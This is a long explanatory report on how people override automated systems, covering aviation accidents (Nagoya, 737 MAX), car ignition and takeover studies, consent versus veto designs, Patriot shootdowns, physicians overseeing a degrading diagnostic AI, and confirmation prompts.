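A partial override can be more dangerous than none, as the crash of China Airlines flight 140 showed. On the night of 26 April 1994, the first officer was manually landing an Airbus A300 at Nagoya under the captain's supervision. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the GO lever, which puts the aeroplane into go-around mode to abandon the landing and climb away. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

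| Seconds after the GO lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust rises and the aeroplane drifts above its landing path |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which take up go-around mode; the first officer is already pushing the column forward |
| 15 | The autopilots start to move the stabilizer nose-up from −5.3 degrees |
| 32 | The stabilizer reaches −12.3 degrees, close to its limit |
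| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots; the stabilizer stays where it is |
| 52 | An automatic stall protection increases thrust, which pushes the nose up further |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust |
| 86 | The aeroplane, already stalled, starts to fall from about 1,730 feet |
| 100 | It hits the ground, killing 264 of the 271 people on board |

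The pilots wanted to descend, but the autopilots were set to climb. The pilots pushed the column, which moved the elevators nose-down, while the autopilots moved the stabilizer nose-up. For some seconds the two effects cancelled, so the crew had little warning from the flight path. But the stabilizer, with the elevators attached, has about three times the area of the elevators alone, and its nose-up effect eventually became stronger than their nose-down effect.

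In most modes, the A300's autopilot disconnected when a pilot pushed or pulled the column with more than 15 kilograms of force. It did not disconnect this way in go-around mode or the final landing mode. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, a hard push in those modes separated the autopilot's actuator from the elevator for as long as the push lasted but left the autopilot in control of the stabilizer, which is the more powerful surface.

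The first officer seems to have noticed the resistance. The cockpit recorder picked up what was probably the sound of the electric trim switch three times, but the switch was designed not to work while an autopilot was engaged. The cockpit had no direct alert that the stabilizer and elevator were opposing each other. A trim wheel and an indicator showed the stabilizer's position, but FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a review of the accident and its lessons, reports that both were outside the pilots' forward view and hard to read in a dark cockpit. The audible warning of stabilizer movement was designed to stay silent while an autopilot was in command.

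The investigators could not determine why the crew pushed against the autopilot instead of disconnecting it, but they offered three possible explanations. The captain may not have known that the autopilots were on, or may have believed that the first officer had already left go-around mode. Or the captain, who had flown Boeing 747s, may have thought that pushing would override the autopilot. The A300 had a separate function that let pilots help the autopilot by pressing on the control wheel while the autopilot was capturing the landing path, which may have encouraged this last belief.

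The crew also had trouble leaving go-around mode. Twice after the autopilots came on, the captain remarked that the aeroplane was still in that mode. The investigators thought the crew had probably only pressed the button for landing mode, which could not cancel a go-around. To cancel it, a pilot had to select new modes for both the aeroplane's direction and its vertical path. The operating manual described the override as a protection against an autopilot behaving abnormally and warned pilots not to use it against one behaving normally, but it did not explain how to tell the difference.

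In March 1985, January 1989 and February 1991, crews flying Airbus aircraft had already pushed against the autopilot and ended up with a badly positioned stabilizer. After the first incident, Airbus made the autopilot disconnect when pilots applied enough force to the controls, except in go-around and final landing modes. In June 1993 it issued a service bulletin, a notice offering airlines a modification, that extended this function to go-arounds above 400 feet. Airbus labelled the bulletin "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". China Airlines judged the modification not urgent and decided to make it when its flight computers next needed repair. The airline had sent eight computers for repair in 1992, but none failed between the bulletin and the accident, so none were modified. The investigators concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the dangerous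 imbalance.

Regulators then made the modification compulsory. France issued its order in August 1994 and allowed 24 months for the work. The FAA's order, which took effect in November, allowed 60 days, and gave airlines 10 days to add a warning to the flight manual. A modified aeroplane could still go out of trim if the crew pushed against a go-around below 400 feet, so the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also wanted pilots to be able to take control by applying a set force at any height and in any phase of flight. The NTSB likewise recommended that the autopilot disconnect under a specified force regardless of altitude or mode. The FAA later revised its general certification rule for autopilots, 14 CFR 25.1329, and its accompanying guidance.

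Disconnecting an autopilot by force is useful only if it happens early. In the 1991 incident, on an Airbus A310 at Moscow, the autopilot eventually disconnected when the crew pushed, because it had changed mode during the climb. By then the stabilizer was at an extreme nose-up position, as it was at Nagoya when the first officer disconnected the autopilot. The nose rose to about 88 degrees, the speed fell to 30 knots, and the aeroplane went through several stalls and steep climbs before the pilots recovered it. They believed throughout that the autopilot was still on. If it had disconnected at the first firm push, the stabilizer would have had little time to move.

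### The Lexus near San Diego: a button that needed a long press

On 28 August 2009 a Lexus ES 350 failed to stop at the end of Highway 125 near San Diego and crashed at very high speed, killing four people. The driver, who had served 19 years with the California Highway Patrol, had the car on loan. An investigator from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that a floor mat made for a different vehicle had apparently trapped the accelerator pedal. The car had a start/stop button instead of a key. Pressing the button stopped the engine at once when the car was stationary, but at speed the driver had to hold it down for up to three seconds. The investigator listed this delay among the significant factors and noted that it was not indicated on the dashboard.

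NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a proposed rule that describes the crash, contains no evidence that the driver tried the button. A clearer case is a July 2007 crash in California in which a Toyota Camry accelerated out of control and hit a Honda Accord, killing the Honda's driver. The Camry's driver reported pressing the power button several times, unaware that it had to be held for three seconds while the car was moving. NHTSA also received complaints from owners who said they had tried the button in a runaway car without success.

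NASA engineers who examined unintended acceleration in Toyota cars for NHTSA explained that the designers had added the three-second delay so that a driver or passenger could not switch off a moving car by accident. They also explained that in an emergency people fall back on the brief push that has always worked, which failed on these cars however often the driver repeated it. At 100 miles an hour a car covers about 134 metres in three seconds, but drivers' ignorance of the delay probably mattered more than its length. A driver who knew to hold the button could have shut off the engine in the time it took to make several short presses.

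The long press was a confirmation step built into the button, and the car required it only when moving. Unlike a shroud over an emergency stop, it guarded against accidental presses by changing what a press did. A short press was enough at other times, so hundreds of ordinary stops trained the driver to use a press that would not work at speed.

Industry and government agreed that there was a problem more readily than they agreed on a binding rule. In January 2011 the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a standards body, published a recommended practice, J2948, under which holding the ignition button for between half a second and two seconds would stop a moving car. NHTSA's proposal that December was stricter, requiring a half-second hold to switch off the engine whether or not the car was moving, and the engine to stop within one second of the first touch. The agency reasoned that most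 manufacturers would need only a software change, and that preventing a single serious injury in three years would justify the cost.

NHTSA acknowledged that its evidence was weak. It relied largely on owners' complaints, which are not a random sample and mostly received no follow-up investigation. It justified acting early by pointing to the spread of keyless ignition, from about 5,000 vehicles in model year 2002 to more than 1.2 million in 2008.

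The proposal had apparently not become law by May 2023, when Safety Research & Strategies (2023), a safety consultancy, wrote that the standard it would have changed had gone 17 years without amendment. Meanwhile, carmakers had widely adopted a different override, the brake-throttle override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is also down. NHTSA had proposed in 2012 to require this override, but NHTSA (2019) withdrew that proposal, partly because carmakers had adopted the override so widely that a rule was unnecessary. Drivers do not have to learn a special action to use it, because they brake anyway, as they did in both of the runaway incidents that NHTSA quotes from its complaints, whereas a standardised button still requires the driver to think of pressing it.

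### Did the crews have a procedure that worked?

The pilots may seem partly to blame for these accidents, because they had a Boeing checklist for a runaway stabilizer, meaning one that moves without a command from the crew. It told them to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, set the cutout switches to off, and trim by hand. The Lion Air aeroplane's previous flight is evidence that this could work. A different crew faced the same 20-degree sensor error, and after several unwanted movements the captain turned the cutout switches off. The captain then turned them back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and turned them off for good. The crew flew on to their destination, trimming with the hand wheel.

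That flight shows that the override was available and sufficient, but not that an ordinary crew would find it in time, which Boeing's safety assessment depended on. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement, immediately act to reduce the force on the control column by re-trimming or other means, and follow the memorised procedure where one applied. On that basis it classed a false activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

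Boeing checked the hazard rating with pilots in a simulator, but the simulation only moved the stabilizer. On all three flights, a false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also received a master caution, a general warning light. Each alert suggested a separate problem, and the pilots had to work out which to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses.

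According to Sumwalt, the crews on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed, and none carried out the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first unwanted movement. The crew of Lion Air 610 did re-trim, as Boeing expected. They did so more than 20 times, but each correction was temporary. Pauses in the movement may also have disguised the fault. Boeing expected pilots to recognise *continuous* nose-down trimming as a runaway, but on the MAX the movement stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and resumed seconds later. A turning trim wheel was not alarming in itself, since another automatic function on the 737 routinely moves the stabilizer in manual flight.

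The previous crew's success did not help the crew of the aeroplane's next flight, Lion Air 610. After the earlier flight landed, its captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the control-feel system. The NTSB's summary of that report does not include the unwanted trimming or the use of the cutout switches.

Recorded data from Ethiopian 302 suggest that the crew used the cutout switches and later reversed them, which does not fit the claim that they ignored the procedure. A critic could still argue that they should have trimmed the aeroplane fully before cutting the power, and kept the speed down, both of which would have made the hand wheel easier to turn. The FAA accepted part of this argument, since the revised checklist includes steps to keep the forces manageable. But a procedure that works only if the crew completes an earlier step well,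 while a stall warning shakes the column, is a weaker safeguard than Boeing's assessment implied.

At Nagoya the simplest procedure was to press the disconnect button, and the operating manual told pilots to do so immediately if they suspected the autopilot was behaving abnormally. The investigators listed the crew's poor understanding, poor coordination and late change of control among the causes, along with the GO lever's design, the missing warning and the uninstalled modification. They recommended better training for the airline, but argued that routine training has limits because people under high stress think less flexibly and the functions involved rarely come up in daily flying. They therefore asked the French authorities and Airbus to review the design, taking into account how pilots behave in emergencies.

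Both views can be partly right. Whether a crew could have saved the aeroplane is a question about the crew's training and performance, while the safety of the design depends on how many crews would have saved it under the same conditions. Three flights are too few to estimate that, but they are enough to show that "the pilot will respond immediately" was a hypothesis Boeing had tested only in an easier situation than the real one.

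To address that gap, the NTSB asked the FAA to require that safety assessments for the MAX and other airliners consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that manufacturers change designs, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilot responses. A joint FAA and industry study had already noted in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

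Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA and the authorities of Canada, Brazil and the European Union had airline pilots with varied experience try out the revised checklists. The regulators concluded that pilots needed special training on the MAX, including sessions in a full flight simulator. The FAA says that under the new design, the crew no longer has to perform any time-critical procedure if MCAS fails.

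## Can a person notice the problem and act in time?

The 737 MAX crews had switches that would stop MCAS, and the crew at Nagoya had a button that would disconnect the autopilots. Neither control could help until someone worked out what the automation was doing. An operator with a working override still has to notice the fault, trust their own judgement over the machine's and regain control in the time that remains. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a commentary by researchers at Duke and Erasmus MC holds that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Sterz and colleagues do not list time separately among their conditions for effective oversight.

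### What automation takes away

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process removes the practice and attention a person needs to take over when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, usually including handling failures. The operator is then less prepared than before for the hardest moments of the job.

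Manual skill fades first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. A former expert who has spent years watching a controller may perform like a beginner. If the chlorine operator takes over the pump by hand and the residual starts to swing, they may not know whether the original fault or their own corrections are causing it.

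Knowledge of the process also fades without use, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace it. The first people to supervise automated plants had often run them by hand, which gave them skills that their successors would never acquire.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds has no such picture and can act only on minimal information.

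People cannot reliably notice problems by watching the controller, because they are bad at watching things that rarely change. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on such things for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, but then it is unclear who would notice a failed alarm. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

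A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the chlorine pump is slowly wearing out. The controller speeds it up a little each day, and the residual stays at 0.5 milligrams per litre until the pump reaches its maximum speed and the reading suddenly falls. An operator who watched only the residual would have seen nothing unusual for weeks. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and should monitor unusual movements in the variables they control. Here that means an alarm on pump speed.

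*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Bainbridge accepted that the problem is smaller where alarms are frequent, because operators then get plenty of practice. The argument therefore applies most strongly to reliable automation, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training.

### How long drivers take to regain control

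Research on automated cars has measured how long the last part of the process takes. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a film while the car drives, but must take over when alerted. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total, nearly all in driving simulators. It measured takeover time from the alert, or from the critical event if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

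The average takeover time across 520 results was 2.72 seconds, and the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Those drivers could probably have acted sooner but had no reason to. Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation, because people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first.

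Some of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, against no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
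| Receiving a takeover request, against none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Sound or vibration in the request, against a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 second faster |

The rows for closed eyes, sound or vibration, and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies. The last row matters for interpreting all the others, because participants in takeover experiments may expect a takeover, and many go through several, whereas a driver on a motorway may face a first request after months without any.

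The average takeover time is also a poor basis for a deadline. Takeover times are skewed by a long tail of slow drivers, so a car that allowed only the average would give a large minority of drivers too little time. Zhang and colleagues found that the conditions that slow the average driver also increase the differences between drivers.

Drivers can start steering or braking long before they understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and defines takeover time as ending with the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10%. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over, ten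 times the average in the simulator studies. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning and most safely with 7. In another study, drivers' awareness of the situation was best with 16 to 30 seconds' warning.

Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the time a car allows for a takeover should equal the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Among the studies that recommended such a time budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds, a total of 8.65 seconds. At 130 kilometres an hour a car covers about 310 metres in that time, so it would have to detect a situation it cannot handle from that far away. Allowing 27 seconds would require detecting it from nearly a kilometre away.

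The review found that outcomes improve as warning time rises above what drivers need, then worsen when the warning comes so early that drivers take it for a false alarm. Recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different drivers in different situations and judged success in different ways.

### Asking for consent or allowing a veto

A driver who receives a takeover request at least knows that the car needs help. Approval gates and veto windows are harder for the person, who has to notice an error in a proposal that the machine presents as normal. Aviation researchers call approval gates management by consent and veto windows management by exception.

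Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested the approval gate by having 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances (instructions that permit a manoeuvre). Each descent contained a conflict. In some, the clearance itself was wrong. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, give the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aeroplane's current one. In other descents, the clearance was sound, but the automation carried it out in a way the pilot would not have wanted.

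The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and allowed actions they should have stopped. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

Too much trust in the automation does not fully explain these results. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automated systems contributed to poor detection.

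People might miss even more errors with a veto than they do at an approval gate, because under a veto silence counts as agreement. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated military drones with four levels of computer support. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed the action through a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Operators at this level showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. With so few participants, the result is suggestive at best.

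Direct comparisons of consent and veto have not clearly shown that either is better. Cummings and Mitchell describe two experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones. Consent gave better awareness and performance than the alternatives in the first experiment but made no difference in the second. *Effect of pilot and air traffic control experiences* reports a drone simulator comparison among pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither, which found no significant difference in performance, workload or awareness. A null result may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Still, a designer should not choose an approval gate on the assumption that it makes people more attentive. A better reason to choose one is that the system takes no action if nobody responds.

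In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. High time pressure and workload shifted their preference towards a veto, which saves them from approving each step. But the pilots Olson and Sarter studied missed the most conflicts under time pressure, so pilots who choose a veto for that reason may fail to use it when it matters.

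A supervisor who spots trouble still has to decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods presented air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers with simulated incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. Controllers found it hard to justify intervening early, because they lacked evidence and intervening would reduce traffic flow. If they waited, they had to take over while the situation was deteriorating.

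Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, meaning a disturbance in the process, from an exception, meaning that whoever is in charge is not handling the disturbance well. At the chlorine plant, a fall in the residual is an anomaly. It becomes an exception only if the controller is failing to correct it, but an alarm set at a fixed residual sounds at the same level whether or not the controller is correcting the fall. They argue that fixed thresholds therefore usually alert the supervisor too early or too late. They also describe steel plants in the 1970s where supervisors often let problems escalate because they were unsure how their actions would interact with the automatic corrections.

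### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army batteries of Patriot, a highly automated air defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft. The shootdowns killed both crew members of a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The U.S. Army Research Laboratory said 18% of Patriot engagements were friendly fire and called that rate unacceptable. Two incidents at that rate imply only about 11 engagements.

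Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes preventing mistaken shootdowns as an essential role of the human operators, which in effect gives them a veto. Conditions in 2003 made that role difficult. The batteries had deployed in the expectation of heavy missile attacks, which would have required quick responses and a good deal of autonomy. Brookings cites a task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, which observed that operating this way required soldiers to trust the automation.

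The findings on the Tornado describe a crew that fired, not one that let a countdown run out. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and in accordance with existing procedures. The British Ministry of Defence found that the system had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The ministry also listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors. Another FlightGlobal article (2004) adds that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power while appearing to the Tornado's crew to work normally.

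Requiring approval would have been a weak safeguard here, since the crew had a classification that called for immediate action and apparently no independent evidence against it. More time would have helped only if the crew could have used it to find such evidence, for example from another radar or a headquarters that was tracking friendly flights.

### When the machine is usually wrong

The Patriot crew faced one false classification under threat of attack. An experiment on heart sounds shows how people respond when a machine's errors accumulate and they are not under attack. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports the experiment, and Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

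Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, and lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also mismatched the audio and visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 6 of the 48 (12.5%) said without being asked that the system had got worse. When asked directly, 37.5% said so.

If 0% reliability means that the AI was wrong every time, each correct answer in the last block was an override. The physicians therefore overrode the AI in at least 58% of cases, when they should have overridden it in all of them. They accepted up to 42% of its wrong answers, though a manager who saw them reject more than half of the AI's answers might think that oversight was working well. The mismatched cues may have made the sounds harder to judge, so some of the failures may not reflect deference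 to the AI.

In the first block, physicians made a different error, rejecting correct answers. The AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they must have done this in at least 9% of cases. Encouraging them to override more often would have helped in the last block, where the AI performed badly, but hurt in the first, so they needed a way to tell which answers were wrong.

One proposed remedy, cognitive forcing, requires people to form their own view before they see the machine's answer. It did not improve performance in this experiment: in the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, that gap may be partly chance, and it does not show that judging first is harmful in general. But a first opinion protects people only if they have good reason to keep it, and a physician who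 is unsure of a heart sound may abandon a correct opinion when the machine gives a different answer.

The experiment tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. The AI also failed more abruptly than most systems do, which should have made the failure easier to notice, so the low detection rates are more worrying. But the physicians had no patients to follow up and no colleagues to consult, both of which can reveal errors in practice.

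*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) also argues against relying on clinicians' watchfulness to catch AI errors, and suggests designs that would support it.

### Sharing the wheel

The arrangements described so far hand control back and forth, so that either the person or the machine is in charge at any moment. In haptic shared control, both act on the same wheel or stick at once. For example, a motor in a car's steering column gently turns the wheel towards the controller's planned path. The driver keeps both hands on the wheel, feels the pull, and can go along with it, resist it, or override it by pushing harder.

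This avoids several of the problems above. The driver doesn't have to find a switch or remember which mode the car is in, and is always doing part of the steering, so never has to resume it unprepared. The driver can also feel through the wheel what the controller is about to do before the car has moved far. The 1.41-second advantage of vibrating alerts over visual ones suggests that touch gets a person's attention quickly.

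The drawback is that a driver who disagrees with the controller has to overpower its motor. If the motor can apply up to 3 newton-metres of torque, the driver feels up to about 1.6 kilograms of force at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. A driver who wants to steer around a pothole while the controller aims for the middle of the lane has to apply that force on top of the normal steering effort until the controller gives way. If the driver relaxes suddenly, the wheel may swing back. A weaker motor makes it easier to override a controller that has misread the lane markings, but gives less help to a driver who is drifting off the road.

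A driver who feels the wheel push back also does not know whether the controller has detected a cyclist or made a mistake. The safe response is to yield in the first case and push harder in the second, and the driver may have less than a second to choose.

The Nagoya crash shows how much it matters whether the pilots and the autopilots move the same control surface. They were moving two different ones. Had they been moving the same one, a hard push on the controls would have corrected the aeroplane's attitude directly. Airbus later modified the autopilot so that pilots could end such a conflict.

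Aircraft designers have disagreed about whether pilots should always be able to override the computer. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) contrasts the Airbus A320, whose pilots could override its protections against extreme manoeuvres only by switching off certain flight computers, with the MD-11 and Boeing 777, which had "soft" limits that the crew could override. A soft limit suits cases where the pilot may know something the computer does not, such as the need to avoid a collision, while a hard limit suits cases where a startled pilot is more likely to be wrong than the computer.

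### Design features that help people intervene

The evidence favours displays that show what the machine is set to do next. Olson and Sarter traced the pilots' misses partly to poor feedback, and the review by Saghafian and colleagues recommends that designers make automated processes observable. In cars, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links head-up displays to takeover times about 15% shorter. There is fairly good evidence that hiding this information causes errors, but weaker evidence on which displays prevent them, and a faster takeover does not show that the driver understood more.

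A useful display for the chlorine operator would show the dose the controller plans for the next half-hour and the reading that plan is based on. At Glassford, it would have shown the false zero, which an operator could have compared with the instrument's own reading.

Alerts have stronger support, especially those people can hear or feel. Both meta-analyses found that takeover requests shorten takeover times, although they differ on how much. But some alerts come too late. In tests of two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* found that takeover requests came on average 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. The average simulator driver needs about five times as long to take over.

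Liang and colleagues suggest also adjusting the warning to the individual driver, so that someone holding a phone would get an earlier takeover request than someone watching the road. They call this approach promising but say it needs more research. A driver's takeover time is hard to predict, and an underestimate leaves the slowest drivers with the least time to spare.

The system should also act on its own if the person does not respond to an alert. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* studied drivers who had been asleep in a simulator. The car first raised the backrest and asked the driver to take over within 30 seconds. A warning tone sounded every 5 seconds, then continuously for the last 5. If the driver did not take over, the car came to a stop. For industrial processes, Bainbridge similarly recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple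 and inexpensive, and a reliable automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. If neither is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

Bainbridge's argument leads most directly to one remedy, which is practice at taking over. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. Drivers' 1-second gain on their second takeover supports the idea, but it comes from repeats within a single experiment, so it is little evidence of how long the benefit lasts. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed systems that shift work between operator and machine as conditions change in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US nuclear regulator. They found better task performance overall, and limited evidence that such systems also help operators recognise failures and recover from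 them.

Practice can also be a test. Neely proposes slipping known errors into the cases that reviewers see, measuring how many they catch, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. Before any patient was harmed, that would reveal a group of physicians who accept 42% of wrong answers. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the system. The two positions are compatible if the inserted errors are few and reviewers learn afterwards which they were. A plant can't insert errors into a live chlorine dose, so its operators would need a simulator.

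## Does an "Are you sure?" step prevent mistaken overrides?

Designers often add a confirmation step to prevent two errors. Someone who notices a fault in time can still press the wrong control, and someone who mistakenly sees a fault can override a controller that was working properly. The step catches some wrong presses but few wrong decisions, and it becomes less effective as people get used to it.

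### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists distinguish slips from mistakes. A slip is an action that the person did not intend. For example, the chlorine operator means to stop pump 2 but clicks on pump 1, or means to enter a set point of 0.5 milligrams per litre but types 5.0. A mistake is an intended action based on a wrong judgement, such as when the operator believes a faulty reading and stops a pump that was dosing correctly.

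An "Are you sure?" prompt does little to prevent mistaken overrides, because the person making the mistake already believes the override is right. The Glassford operator who had the alarms suppressed had a reason that seemed good, and would probably have answered "Yes". To change such a decision, a prompt would have to include information the operator lacked, such as the fact that the dosing pumps were running at 90% of capacity.

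An "Are you sure?" prompt is better suited to catching slips, but it usually comes at the wrong moment. According to NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which the regulator's staff use to review control rooms, confirmation steps tend to appear just after people have acted, when they are still content with their choice. NRC's *Soft Controls* (2000), the research report behind that advice, gives an example from the psychologist Donald Norman. A user tells a computer to delete a file, confirms the deletion twice, and only then realises that the file was their most important work. The computer displayed the file's name, but the user was thinking about whether to delete, not which file.

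A prompt is more useful when the person has chosen the right object but entered the wrong value. NRC describes a test of new pump drives at a US reactor running at 68% power. Before raising the flow of cooling water from 51% to 53%, staff planned to type the command for returning to 51%, without pressing Enter, so that they could reverse the change quickly. Someone transposed two digits and then pressed Enter by accident, and the reactor's power changed by 15 percent in 40 seconds. A confirmation step might have prevented this by stopping the accidental Enter from taking effect, and a message warning of a large drop in flow could have exposed the typing error.

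NRC therefore recommends that a confirmation message state the object, the action, its size and its likely consequences. The operator at the chlorine plant would have almost no chance of noticing the slip from "Are you sure?" but could notice it from "Raise the set point from 0.5 to 5.0, ten times the present dose?"

### What repetition does to a prompt

Even a well-written message doesn't help if operators don't read it. People pay less attention to a prompt when they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. NRC quotes the process-safety writer Trevor Kletz and colleagues, who described chemical plants where the computer displayed each entry for checking until the operator pressed Enter a second time. After a while, new operators learned simply to press Enter twice.

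Most of the experiments come from computer security. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) first tested people who had not yet seen the dialog being tested. They paid online participants to review games, one of which seemed to need new software. The installation window named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". One group saw a plain window. A second group also had to click OK on a second pop-up that asked them to look at the publisher's name, which is close to an "Are you sure?" step. A third group had to retype the name before installing. Counting the experiment's other groups, 2,277 people reached the window.

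| What the window required | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 61% | 63% |
| Clicking OK on a second pop-up | 55% | 68% |
| Retyping the publisher's name | 32% | 60% |

People who saw the plain window barely distinguished between the two publishers. The second pop-up helped a little, though with about 90 people in each group the difference may be partly chance. Retyping helped much more, but about a third still installed the suspicious software. Of those 31 people, 23 later picked the misspelt name from a list. Retyping had made them notice the warning sign, but they went ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software made them feel safe.

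Another experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which 872 people finished, tested habituation directly. Participants had five minutes to dismiss as many pop-ups as they could. At first only the "Yes" button worked, and one field in each pop-up showed a useless running count. After two and a half minutes, that field began to show an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the plain dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and 61% never did, although it stayed in every later pop-up and eventually changed to capital letters. Highlighting the field in yellow and black made almost no difference (15%). People who had dismissed only 22 pop-ups before the change did no better than those who had dismissed them for the full two and a half minutes.

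Some versions of the dialog made people wait, or do something with the field, before "Yes" would work. With these versions, 44% to 74% of people noticed the instruction at once, and retyping the field's contents was again the most effective. These versions also took longer to get through. Even after practice, sweeping the mouse across the text added 3 to 4 seconds.

Everyone in that experiment had seen many pop-ups before the instruction appeared, so the 14% does not show how much of the inattention came from repetition. The follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied the number of earlier pop-ups. According to the summary in *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019), participants habituated less to the dialogs that required more interaction.

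Busse and colleagues confirmed the habituation effect with 1,236 participants, who earned a small sum for each dialog they handled correctly and lost their whole bonus if they ignored an instruction. Participants ignored fewer instructions when money was at stake, especially when each click earned more. Operators have far more to lose than a bonus, so they may read prompts more carefully than people in these experiments did.

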